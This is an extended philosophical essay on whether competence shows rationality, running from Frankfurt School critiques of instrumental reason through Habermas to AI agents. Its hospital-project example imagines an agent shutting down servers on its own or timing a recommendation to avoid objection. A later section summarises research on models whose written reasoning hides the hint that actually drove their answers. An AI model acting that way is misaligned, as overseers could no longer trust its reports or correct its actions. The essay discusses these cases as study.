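For the fourth step, Horkheimer imagines powerful economic groups that would gain by replacing democracy with a dictatorship. If reason covers only means, the only rational objection they have to consider is that the plan might endanger their own interests. In his wartime essay *The End of Reason*, he writes that when dictators appeal to reason, they mean that they have the most tanks, that they were rational enough to build them, and that others should be rational enough to give in.

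The third step doesn't give this one enough support. A person who thinks that reason can't judge ends may still hate dictatorship, and she can plan against it as carefully as the dictator plans to keep power. The third step implies only that reason favours neither of them. Horkheimer fills the gap by claiming that only small, wealthy groups have ever really been free to choose among values, and that they protected their privileges whenever these were at stake. If he is right, reason as a neutral tool will mostly serve the people who already have power. But historians could dispute this claim about who owns the tool without disagreeing with him about reason.

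### A history, a warning and a claim about reason

Horkheimer makes a historical claim, a moral claim and a conceptual claim. The historical claim is that Europeans once believed that reason could be used to judge ends, and gradually stopped believing it. In his account, sceptics used reason to discredit superstitions, then used the same methods against ideas such as natural justice. The Reformation trained people to subordinate their lives to distant religious goals, and once those goals had faded, people worked for work's sake. The moral claim is that a society that no longer uses reason to judge ends has no rational defence against tyranny.

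The conceptual claim is that reason includes judging ends, so a being that excelled at finding means but could do nothing else would not be fully rational. Only this claim bears directly on whether competence shows rationality. It does not depend on the history, which Horkheimer himself weakens by saying that both kinds of reason were present from the beginning. The warning does not establish it either, because the belief that reason is only skill at means could be dangerous and still be true.

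If reason includes the ability to judge ends, as the Frankfurt School held, then success at a stated goal is little evidence of that part of rationality. A program that schedules trains could do equally well by its own measure whether it sent them to seaside resorts or to prison camps, but a planner who could judge ends would refuse to send them to the camps.

A refusal wouldn't prove that a system had objective reason, though, since its developers may have trained it to turn down such requests. It would be better evidence if the system recognised a bad end that nobody had warned it about and explained what was wrong with it. But Horkheimer offers no test for distinguishing such insight from views absorbed from training text.

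### From mastering nature to mastering people

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and the philosopher Theodor Adorno ask what this kind of reasoning does to the people who practise it. They use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, not only the eighteenth-century movement. Its aim was to free people from fear by giving them power over nature. The first chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, begins with Francis Bacon, who hoped that systematic inquiry would make people nature's masters.

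To control things, people have to predict them, and they do this by treating each thing as an instance of a general kind. Horkheimer and Adorno contrast ancient sacrifice with a modern laboratory. A deer that a priest offered in place of a girl was holy, and nobody could swap it for another at the last moment. A laboratory rabbit is only a specimen, so any other rabbit would do.

The Frankfurt School thinkers thought people end up treating each other and themselves in the same way. In a labour market, a worker's birth doesn't matter, which is a gain, but she has to shape her abilities to fit what sells and control her desires so that she can work to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their most extreme example, the orgies in the novels of the Marquis de Sade. The participants organise their pleasure so strictly that the organisation matters more than the pleasure, and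 they subjugate other people to it.

Readers disagree about whether the domination of nature or the domination of people came first. On a common reading, the attempt to dominate nature inevitably corrupts reason and leads to the domination of people. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) replies that this reverses the book's argument, because Horkheimer and Adorno trace the decline of reason to societies in which some people already dominated others. The first chapter partly supports this reply by connecting abstract thought with landowners like Odysseus, who could contemplate things from a distance because other people handled those things for them. But Horkheimer and Adorno also find the urge to control nature in the oldest myths, so it is hard to say when, if ever, reason was free of it.

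Neither reading shows that a skilled planner is irrational, since someone can plan very well and still oppress people. But Horkheimer and Adorno give a useful warning about measurement when they write that enlightened thinkers distrust whatever fails "the standard of calculability and utility". Evaluators of AI systems who rely on automatic scoring can leave qualities such as tact or good judgement out of the score without having decided that they don't matter.

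### Efficiency as a form of control

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, applied the critique to prosperous democracies. His *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) begins by claiming that a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevails in advanced industrial societies. He asks, ironically, what could be more rational than suppressing individuality to mechanise painful but necessary work, or merging companies into more productive ones. He argues that people accept this control because it gives them a comfortable life, and that anyone who objects to it seems to be objecting to comfort.

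Cressman argues in *On fifty years of One-Dimensional Man* that Marcuse's book remains important for its attack on the idea that technology is neutral. This complaint differs from Horkheimer's and is hard to reconcile with it. Horkheimer worried that reason as an instrument can serve any end, whereas Marcuse thought that the instruments of his time already favoured some ends over others. For example, a workers' cooperative could in principle own software that times how long each warehouse worker takes over a parcel. But only the supervisor has a screen showing the times, so the software suits a hierarchy better.

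Marcuse's argument also gives a reason to be careful with measures of success. An economy that gives people what they want may have first taught them to want what it produces, so their satisfaction alone doesn't show that the economy is rational. Similarly, a video recommendation system whose stated goal is to raise users' satisfaction ratings could do so by gradually making users less demanding. It would be highly competent at its goal, but the ratings would no longer be independent evidence that it was serving its users.

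Such influence is hard to tell from ordinary learning, because people's wants also change when they read a good book or hear a good argument. To call one change manipulation and the other education, Marcuse needs a standard for judging wants that doesn't depend only on what people now want. That standard is the objective reason that Horkheimer thought modern societies had lost.

### Deciding and choosing

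Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the critique into computing with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by rewording what users typed. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In a chapter called "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason", he quotes Horkheimer's lament that justice, equality, happiness and tolerance have lost their intellectual roots, and credits him with seeing the problem long before computers gave it a concrete form.

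Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding from choosing. His example is a program by Terry Winograd that moved simulated blocks and could answer questions about its actions. If a user asked why it had picked up a block, it would name the step this served. If she kept asking, it would eventually reply that she had told it to. Everything up to that point is deciding, which a computer can do. According to Weizenbaum, the explanation of a truly human act ends with "because I chose to". But he observed that many workers make decisions all day without making any choices.

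An AI agent with a stated goal resembles Winograd's program, however many steps separate the instruction from the action. A present-day language model could produce the sentence "because I chose to", so an evaluator would learn little by asking it why it acted.

Weizenbaum admired Horkheimer, so "because I chose to" is also an odd place for him to stop. Horkheimer complained that modern people treat ultimate ends as mere matters of choice. A person who adopts an end for no reason shows independence but hasn't judged the end. Weizenbaum's distinction serves his purpose only if choosing includes judgement. He thought human judgement grows out of having a body, a childhood and relationships with other people, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in these matters.

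John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, had asked what a judge knows that we couldn't tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He argued that the limits on using computers are moral, so we should not give them tasks that demand wisdom while we have no way of making them wise. In a harsh review, McCarthy objected that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by those in authority.

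McCarthy and Weizenbaum were partly arguing about different questions. McCarthy asked what a computer could know, which better computers could help to answer. Weizenbaum also asked who should pass sentence on a person. If it is wrong for a machine to do this, it is wrong even for a very competent one, so his moral objection doesn't depend on the machine being irrational and can't show that it is.

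### Ends that people find along the way

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, gave a more recent version of the critique in a Boston Review essay (2024), which argues that AI researchers have equated intelligence with reaching goals since the 1950s. In 1957 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw built the General Problem Solver, which used means-ends analysis. The program compared its current situation with its goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. It worked best with a clearly defined goal and fixed rules.

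Morozov thinks this reflects the institutions that paid for the research. Companies, government agencies and the military wanted to automate office work, and Simon had studied public administration before he turned to machines. Winograd later made a similar connection when he compared the techniques of AI with bureaucracy as Weber described it. Morozov adds that even critics who gave up trying to imitate human intelligence, as Winograd did in the 1980s, still designed tools to help people reach goals they already had.

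Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist. Storm imagined a Stone Age man who strolls through a field of stones, content and thinking about nothing in particular, until he notices one that would make a good spearhead. He gets the idea for the project from the stone, and if he spoils it while shaping it, he can find another use for it. Storm contrasted this with design, in which a person starts with a purpose and then looks for materials. Morozov calls the wider ability ecological reason. It includes curiosity and play, and lets people discover ends while they are busy with something else.

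Unlike Horkheimer's objective reason, ecological reason doesn't require belief in a rational order of the universe, which makes it easier to accept. But Storm's wanderer only finds ends. If he sees a stone and thinks of making a spear, he still has to judge whether to use it to hunt deer or to attack his neighbour. Morozov looks to politics for that judgement. He describes the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky, who wanted to use computers to simulate several paths a society could take, so that citizens could compare the consequences and choose by their own values.

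Morozov denies that a machine could exercise ecological reason. He compares it to giving a computer a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an inkblot. The computer could produce answers, but they would be hollow because it has not had the upbringing among people that gives such answers meaning. This is a claim about meaning, so no success rate could refute it. The behaviour is easier to test, since an evaluator could give an agent a failed piece of work and see whether it notices other possible uses for the result. METR found that none of the evaluations its models designed was useful, which suggests that open-ended work of this kind was still hard for them in 2026, but this is only one task.

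The history is weaker evidence about current systems. Office managers wanted a tool for reaching fixed goals, but later tools may be able to do other things. Morozov partly accepts this. He writes that today's models have no built-in purpose and lend themselves to experiment, and he used several to build a language-learning program he hadn't planned to make. His main complaint about them is that the companies that own them treat users as consumers.

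### Many ends at once

The political theorist Adrian Blau gives the most direct defence of instrumental reason. In *Defending Instrumental Rationality against Critical Theorists* (2021), he argues that the Frankfurt School and its successors describe instrumental rationality too narrowly and often blame it for the faults of capitalism. If a company finds an efficient way to exploit its workers, the problem is its goal, and people who want to stop it also need effective means.

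Blau's central point is that people almost always have several ends, and that one end can rule out immoral means to another. Suppose a hospital manager wants to shorten a waiting list. The quickest way would be to delete some names, but she also wants the patients to get treatment and the records to be accurate, so she can't accept that means. Blau calls such an end a side-constraint. Reasoning well about means therefore doesn't make a person with moral ends amoral.

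He also argues that instrumental rationality can help people choose their ends. The manager might want her hospital to become the best in the country. When she works out what that would take, she may find that it's impossible, that it would ruin the emergency department, or that she wanted it only because it would attract good doctors, whom she could attract in other ways. In each case, thinking about means and consequences gives her a reason to give up the end.

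This is a strong reply to the view of instrumental reason as a machine with one goal. It also exposes a weakness in Horkheimer's account. He holds that people who reason subjectively, if they consider ends at all, assume that those ends should serve the self-preservation of a person or a community. Decision theorists don't assume this, and in their theory a rational agent can spend her life fighting malaria even if doing so harms her greatly.

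But a dictator also has many ends. He may spare a city because he wants its factories, or give up a campaign when he sees what he would lose. His ends could pass every test that the manager applied to hers. Horkheimer had already accepted that people can compare two aims by their contribution to a third, so he and Blau disagree only about ends that fit together and are achievable but are still appalling. Blau can say that these ends are wrong for reasons outside instrumental rationality, and he accepts that the substance of the critics' complaints matters. That answer defends instrumental rationality as part of reason without showing that it is all of reason.

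An evaluator could test the data-storage agent by varying the size of the saving and the importance of the records. This would show whether the agent's ends constrained each other in the way Blau describes, but not whether it could tell a good end from a bad one.

### Judging ends without a cosmic order

Objective reason also has a problem, because few people now believe in the rational order that Plato and the scholastics described. If judging ends requires such an order, perhaps nobody can do it, and it would be unfair to call a machine irrational for lacking an ability that people also lack.

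Horkheimer took this seriously himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected metaphysical systems in the 1930s because human knowledge is finite and changes with people's historical situation. *Eclipse of Reason* does not propose a return to Plato. In a note from the late 1960s, he wrote that nobody can form a positive conception of the good, but that one can define it as the attempt to abolish evil.

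That gives him a modest way of criticising ends. We can object to a prison camp without knowing what the best life is. Horkheimer thought that the desire to escape suffering is a natural fact that needs no justification, and that compassion extends that desire to other people. But compassion is a feeling, and someone who lacks it may ask why a stranger's suffering should matter to him. Horkheimer must then either answer without relying on the feeling or accept that his objection to the camp rests on something other than reason.

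In *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer offers another possibility, that reason could be universal only as an agreement among the interests of all individuals. He adds that any appeal to that universality sounds false in a society of conflicting groups. On this view, an end is reasonable if it could be part of such an agreement. This standard requires no cosmic order, and it explains why a dictator's ends are unreasonable even when they are perfectly consistent with one another. It leaves open how people could find out what everyone would agree to.

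*A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (1995) describes objective reason more simply, as reflecting on one's goals and trying to determine which preferences one ought to hold. Most people have done this, for example when deciding whether to go on wanting revenge. The description doesn't prove that there are right answers, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who say that reason covers only means. They have to explain what people are doing when they seem to reason about their ends.

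### Habermas against his teachers

Habermas accepted much of this criticism of modern society but thought that Horkheimer and Adorno had gone too far. If reason itself is an instrument of domination, so are the arguments in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no grounds for believing them. Critics of society would also have nothing to appeal to.

Parts of the book are open to this objection, including the flat statement that "Enlightenment is totalitarian". Its defenders can answer that a critic can, without contradiction, use a faulty instrument to show that it is faulty. A shopkeeper who weighs the same bag of flour twice and gets two different results has used her scales to show that they are unreliable, but she still doesn't know how much the flour weighs. Similarly, Horkheimer and Adorno might show that instrumental reason defeats its own purposes and still be unable to say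 what good reasoning would be.

Adorno looked to modern art for help with the paradox of reason criticising itself. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Habermas and the Light of Reason* reports Habermas's view that Adorno coped with this paradox better than Horkheimer because he had found an independent source of insight in the experience of art. The essay then asks whether art can replace the broader reason that the Frankfurt School had once hoped for, and whether Adorno could point to any institution outside art that embodied it. A painting may convince someone that her society is cruel, but it is less useful to a council choosing between a library and a pool.

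The objection weakens Horkheimer's four steps much less than it weakens *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. In the four steps, Horkheimer criticises subjective reason from the standpoint of a wider reason that includes it, so he doesn't condemn the reasoning he relies on. But the four steps don't explain how people judge ends when they no longer believe in a rational cosmos.

*Rethinking the Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2006) argues that Habermas's own solution weakened the concept of instrumental reason as a tool for criticising injustice, and that his theory can't reveal the roots of modern people's loss of freedom. Habermas did at least look for the missing account in something people do every day when they defend their claims to one another with reasons.

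## Can an AI system give reasons, as Habermas requires?

In Habermas's view, how rational people are depends less on what they know than on how they use it. *The Theory of Communicative Action* starts from two cases, making an assertion and acting to reach a goal. Suppose one person says that a bridge is closed, and another takes the ring road to arrive by noon. Both rely on knowledge that could be wrong. The speaker claims that her statement is true, and the driver claims that his route will get him there in time. A critic could answer that the bridge reopened yesterday, or that the ring road is slow at that hour.

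For Habermas, an assertion or action is rational to the extent that the person responsible for it can defend it against criticism with reasons. The same standard applies to goal-directed action because such action rests on a prediction ("if I take the ring road, I'll arrive by noon") that people can dispute like any other statement. Habermas therefore keeps instrumental rationality in his account, as one of the things people can argue about.

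In later work, Habermas says that a successful actor has acted rationally only if he knows why he succeeded and this knowledge at least partly motivated him. A driver who takes the ring road out of habit may arrive by noon without meeting the second condition. A rational choice can also turn out badly, as in decision theory.

Habermas applies the word "rational" to persons and to what they say and do. He writes that ministers and bus conductors can be rational, but animals, lilac bushes and mountains can't. A construction plan or a repair can be irrational, but a storm can't. His examples don't include an AI system that writes construction plans. People can criticise and defend such a system's plans, but it is less clear whether the system can defend them itself.

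### Influence and agreement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas distinguished in his early work between action based on choosing efficient means and action that people coordinate through norms they agree on. The first kind is instrumental when someone deals with things, and strategic when she tries to influence other people's choices. In communicative action, people coordinate their plans by reaching an understanding.

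Suppose an AI agent that reviews a company's projects concludes that the company should cancel an appointment system it is building for a hospital. If the agent shuts down the project's servers to save money, its behaviour has the form of instrumental action. If it delays its recommendation until the project manager is on holiday, so that nobody will object, it behaves strategically. To act communicatively, it would have to explain its reasons to the manager and let the outcome depend on whether they convince her.

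People who act communicatively still have goals. *Basic Concepts in Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action* explains that they pursue these goals on the basis of a shared understanding, or with the aim of reaching one. Communicative action is distinctive in how people coordinate what they do. *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding* reports that Habermas distinguishes coordination by influence from coordination by consent. He denies that consent is just another effect a speaker can produce, because the listener must be free to say no. A bribe might get the manager to sign the cancellation, but it wouldn't convince her that cancelling is right.

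Habermas also distinguishes full agreement from a weaker kind of understanding. When someone announces that she is leaving tomorrow, her listeners can see why it makes sense for her without wanting to leave too. They fully agree with her only if they accept a claim for the same reasons she does. The manager could therefore understand why an agent told to cut costs would recommend cancelling the project, and still not agree that the company should cancel it.

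### Three challenges to a recommendation

According to Habermas, a listener can reject an utterance as a whole by objecting that it is untrue, that it is wrong by recognised norms, or that the speaker doesn't mean it. A speaker therefore implicitly vouches for the truth of her statement, the rightness of her act and her own sincerity. Habermas calls these validity claims.

Suppose the agent writes that finishing the hospital system would cost another $300,000 and bring in $250,000, so the company should cancel it. The manager first challenges the truth of the forecast, which leaves out an $80,000 maintenance contract that the hospital may sign when the system is ready. The agent replies that the chance of a contract is about 50%, which raises the expected income to $290,000 and still leaves a loss of $10,000. The manager thinks the chance is 80%, which would raise the expected income to $314,000.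 The project breaks even if the chance is 62.5% ($50,000 ÷ $80,000). They now disagree about how likely the contract is, which they can investigate by, for example, checking how many earlier customers signed one.

If the evidence supports the agent, the manager may instead object on grounds of rightness. She says the company promised the hospital this system, and patients will miss appointments without it. Repeating that the project will lose $10,000 doesn't answer her, because she no longer disputes the figure. The agent would have to give reasons that the hospital could also accept, such as that another supplier can deliver a better system sooner. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) discusses Habermas's discourse principle, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone taking part in a practical discussion of it could approve of it.

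The manager then discovers that the finance director has told the agent to find three projects to cancel this quarter. She asks whether the forecast was really its reason. More arguments about the forecast won't help, because a sound argument can conceal a motive. People usually judge sincerity by whether a person's actions match their words. The manager can do something similar by running the agent again with the same figures but without the director's instruction. If it now recommends finishing the project, the instruction affected its original recommendation, and its explanation left that out.

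### Monti's linguistic machines

A language model can produce a suitable reply to each of these challenges. Monti, a philosopher at the University of Milan-Bicocca, denies that it makes or defends validity claims by doing so. He notes that Habermas never dealt with generative AI systematically, so he applies the theory himself. He argues that chatbots perform impressively in conversation but lack what Habermas called communicative competence, the practical knowledge that lets speakers raise validity claims and respond to them. Communicative competence differs from competence at reaching stated goals.

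Monti considers the three claims in turn. A chatbot's statements are statistically related to statements in its training text, but the chatbot has no experience of the world to check them against. Judgements of rightness depend on social relations between people who share a way of life, and a chatbot isn't one of those people. Sincerity requires that what a speaker says match her inner states, and he holds that a chatbot has none.

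Monti also argues that a communicative agent can step back from the norms that guide it and change course because of the reasons it hears. Chatbots correct mistakes that users point out and change their style on request, but developers set the chatbots' operating guidelines and often don't disclose them. If a developer bans certain words, Monti writes, the chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or revise it. He calls such systems "linguistic machines" because they take part in discussions without being communicative agents.

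Habermas thought comparing the mind to a computer was misleading, because people learn to think by growing up among others. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, suggests that the comparison is less misleading for language models than for ordinary software, because language models learn from a huge record of people exchanging reasons. But he adds that people become responsible for their actions by learning to account for themselves to others, and reading the record of such exchanges is not the same as taking part in them.

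The argument about truth applies better to a chatbot that answers from its training text than to an agent with tools. An agent that claims to have fixed a piece of software can run the tests, find that it was wrong and withdraw the claim. Habermas thought that people learn when they act on expectations that turn out to be wrong, and the agent's correction at least has that form. The agent receives the test results only as more text, but an objection on that ground would also apply to the manager, who reads her sales figures on a screen, and nobody concludes that she has no access to sales.

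Rightness is harder for the agent. If the manager breaks her promise to the hospital, its staff can complain to her and stop trusting her, and she bears the consequences. If the agent makes a promise, the hospital will hold the company to it, and the agent may have no record of the promise in its next session. Engineers could give it a record, but the hospital would still need a reason to treat the agent itself as bound by the promise.

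Monti overstates the point about guidelines if "contest" only means stating objections, because a language model can write a good criticism of a rule it operates under. It can't revise the rule, but few employees can revise company policy either. The more serious doubt is whether its criticism is connected to what it does next. Monti cites research which found that the values a model expresses shift with the context, making it more like a mixture of cultural perspectives than a person with her own values. A model that changes its position after an argument may be responding to the argument, or it may respond the same way to any sufficiently insistent message.

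### Replies that people prefer

A model's skill at persuading people doesn't remove this doubt. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) applied Habermas's theory to ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They simulated discussions between posters and three language models. They then compared how often the models' counter-arguments and human ones showed particular illocutionary intents, meaning what a speaker is doing in saying something, such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. They focused on replies that had changed the poster's mind.

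All three models expressed these intents effectively, and often more than people did. Their replies also closely matched the intent of the person they were answering, a strategy Dönmez and Falenska found strongly associated with a change of opinion. Crowd workers found the models' arguments more agreeable and consistently preferred them to the human ones. Since the discussions were simulated, this doesn't show that the models would have changed the original posters' minds.

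The study measured what the text conveys, and "I understand your perspective" conveys an attempt to build trust whether or not the writer intends one. Matching the other person's manner helps a speaker get their own way as well as reach an understanding, so a strategic speaker has good reason to do it. Dönmez and Falenska suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to mirror human communication and could make people more susceptible to the models' influence. In the hospital case, a manager who gives in because the agent was considerate has been influenced, but whether she also agrees depends on how she judges the forecast.

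### Did the stated reason do the work?

Researchers can test language models against Habermas's condition that an actor's knowledge must be part of what moved him. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

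"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models mention hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models usually argued for the answer as if they had worked it out from the question. The paper also describes a model trained in six environments that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

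An agent's failure to mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Suppose the finance director's instruction would decide the agent's recommendation in half of all cases, and that the agent mentions the instruction in 25% of those cases and never in the others. An explanation that omits the instruction lowers the probability that it was decisive from 50% to about 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875). The manager has learned very little, so it makes sense for her to rerun the agent without the instruction.

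A model can also give a false account of its method when it has nothing to gain by it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its internal activity estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in writing. That explanation would justify the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

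Other experiments suggest that models' accounts of themselves are sometimes better than that. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things like flats and holidays by weighing their features. For one buyer, quiet might count three times as much as natural light. The researchers generated the weights at random, so the models couldn't guess them from what people usually want. The models could report their learned weights fairly accurately, and further training in reporting them made the reports more accurate, even for choices that this training hadn't covered.

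Lindsey (2025) tested a more immediate kind of self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He found the pattern of activity that represents a concept in a model, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so these answers were not lucky guesses.

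In a further test, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, then wrote "bread" as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for having thought of it, though it had never chosen the word. Whether it accepted the word apparently depended on a trace of its earlier state as well as on the text.

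People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In experiments described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down.

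These tasks differ too much from the tests on models to show whether people or models confabulate more. They do show that Habermas can't require perfect insight into one's own motives without disqualifying nearly everyone. A more realistic requirement would also consider whether people later act on the reasons they give. Someone who says she chose a car for its safety may be wrong about what moved her. But giving that reason commits her to taking safety seriously from now on, so her friends can expect her to do so and ask her to explain herself if she doesn't.

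The manager can hold the agent to its reasons by testing them. If the agent says that a chance of a maintenance contract above 62.5% would change its recommendation, she can give it good evidence that the chance is 80% and see whether the recommendation changes. The models in these experiments are more than a year old, so their scores may not hold for newer ones, but her test doesn't depend on those scores. It requires the agent, or someone else, to keep a record of what the agent said.

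### Heath and rational choice

An economist might ask why agents need communicative rationality. Habermas holds that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones, since a lie works only because listeners generally expect speakers to mean what they say. Rational choice theory, which applies decision theory's idea of rationality to people who interact, can explain that expectation differently. If the company compares the project agent's forecasts with the results every quarter, an agent that cares only about being believed has good reason to be accurate. This explanation fails where nobody can check what the agent says, as when it reports its motive.

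Joseph Heath examined the dispute at length in *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001). He considers rational choice theory the best version of the instrumental view, but he agrees with Habermas that it can't explain social order by itself. For example, two companies might have to choose a file format, each wanting to use whatever the other chooses. Either format would work if they both chose it, but each company has to guess what the other expects it to choose, and their preferences don't settle that. A norm, such as following the industry standard, would settle it.

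Habermas uses speech to explain why norms bind people. A speaker who invokes a norm vouches that she could defend it, and listeners rely on that. Heath rejects this explanation and treats following a norm as a distinct kind of rational action, alongside the pursuit of good outcomes. A simple version of his theory could score an action on its expected results and, separately, on how well it fits the norms that apply. Cancelling the hospital system scores $10,000 better on results than finishing it, but an agent that gives keeping the company's promise a weight equivalent to $30,000 would finish it. The agent could do this without speaking to anyone.

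If a theory of this kind is right, the capacity to argue is less central to rationality than Habermas thinks, and a system could have an important part of practical rationality by following norms reliably. A defender of Habermas can ask what determines the weight an agent gives to a norm. Suppose the hospital finds another supplier and releases the company from its promise. An agent that gave the promise a fixed weight would keep building a system that nobody wants. To stop giving it weight at the right time, the agent has to understand that the promise counted because the hospital was relying on it. People generally learn such things by talking to each other, though an agent could also learn this one from a cancelled order.

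Heath also criticises Habermas's principle that moral norms must be acceptable to everyone affected, and uses game theory to examine how much agreement moral argument can be expected to produce. If it can't be expected to produce much, then an agent that can't find reasons acceptable to both the company and the hospital may be failing at something people can't do either.

### Fluent excuses and silent skill

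One objection to Habermas's standard is that it rewards skill at arguing. Someone who can defend any claim will seem more rational than someone who is usually right but gets flustered when questioned. Language models make the objection more pressing because they are especially good at producing fluent justifications. The crowd workers who preferred the models' counter-arguments would probably also have liked the models' excuses for their mistakes.

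The objection succeeds against a test that only checks whether a system gives reasons. Habermas requires claims that can stand up to criticism, so an evaluator also has to check how the system responds to criticism. She can tell one copy of the project agent that the chance of a maintenance contract is 80%, and another that it is 55%, and press both equally hard to change their recommendation. Only the first copy should change it, because 55% is below the break-even point. However well it writes, a copy fails if it gives way to pressure at 55% or ignores a good reason to change at 80%.

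This test still measures only how the agent responds to reasons about truth. For rightness, the evaluator has no break-even point. She could check whether the agent treats like cases alike: if it accepted the hospital's promise as a reason, it should give the same weight to a promise made to a school. This check would catch an agent that says whatever suits the current conversation, but an agent with terrible norms would pass if it applied them consistently.

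Critics can also object that Habermas leaves out competent agents that don't speak. A crow that bends a wire into a hook to lift food out of a tube is using a means to an end, and it may bend the wire again if the hook slips. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. A chess engine finds better moves than any grandmaster but can't explain them in words.

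Habermas can account for some of these cases, because he allows that goal-directed actions express implicit knowledge, or know-how that could in principle be stated explicitly. He doesn't make clear who must be able to state it. If an observer may do so, the crow qualifies, because a biologist can state the facts about wires and tubes that its behaviour relies on. The chess engine also qualifies, because its programmers can print out every line of play it searched. If the actor must do so, a carpenter who can't explain how she gets a joint to fit counts as less rational in her work than an apprentice who can explain it from a manual.

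Habermas could reply that the carpenter gives reasons in the rest of her life, and that we call her work rational partly for that reason. The reply applies less easily to the stroke patient, and not at all to the crow or the engine. It would be simpler to say that being able to answer for one's actions and being good at them are separate parts of rationality. The carpenter has more skill than she can put into words. A language model that explains carpentry well but has never cut a joint may have neither ability, since its explanation need not describe anything it does.

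## Must a rational agent be able to judge its ends?

A person can give good reasons for every step she takes towards a goal but have no reason for the goal itself. On the instrumental view, she may still be perfectly rational. Its defenders hold that reasoning can show people how to get what they want, but not what to want.

### Why reason might be limited to means

David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it depended on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink from a bottle without knowing it contains bleach. If there was no such mistake, he thought it was not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

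Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), where he called reason "a gun for hire". He thought practical reasoning always starts from some value that it hasn't established, as with the council that had to choose between a swimming pool and a library.

But reasoning about facts also starts from unproven assumptions, and few people conclude that reason can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. People test beliefs against each other and against experience, and they seem to test values in a similar way. For example, someone may believe that promises are always binding until she imagines having promised to hide a murderer. To limit reason to means, Simon would have to show that imagining such a case doesn't test her belief.

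In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick treats instrumental rationality as the part that every theory of rationality accepts, but denies that it is the whole. He adds conditions on preferences, including that a rational person should not have a preference she would prefer not to have. A smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke fails this condition. But a contented tyrant could pass it, just as he could pass the tests of ends that Blau allows.

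### Two poisoners

Suppose two men each set out to poison an uncle because his whistling annoys them. The first works out the dose, buys arsenic, puts it in his uncle's tea and kills him. The second bungles it, which he could do in several ways:

- He drops the cup.
- He puts sugar in the tea, believing that it is arsenic.
- He has the arsenic and an opportunity every afternoon. He knows he has to put it in the tea and still intends to kill his uncle, but he never does it.

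A success rate would count all of these as failures. Yet dropping a cup is only clumsy, and Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that fumbling doesn't make people irrational, however often it stops them from reaching their ends. An honest mistake doesn't make them irrational either. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Christine Korsgaard gives the example of a woman who makes herself a martini with white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. Her action makes sense given her belief.

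Only the man who never acts shows what philosophers usually call instrumental irrationality, and even he may just need time. In *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), a reply to his critics, Raz describes a smoker who knows he has to stop at once but isn't yet irrational, because he is still working up the nerve. We can suppose the poisoner has no such excuse.

Hume would find nothing contrary to reason in the first man's desire to kill. What he would find wrong with the man who never acts is less clear. He wrote that our desires give way when we see that the means won't work, but not that reason requires us to use means that will. A decision theorist would call the man irrational for not acting if he prefers murder, with all its risks and drawbacks, to leaving his uncle alone. But if "preference" just means what a person chooses, his inaction shows that he prefers to leave his uncle alone, and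 the theorist has no grounds for calling him irrational.

### Korsgaard's argument

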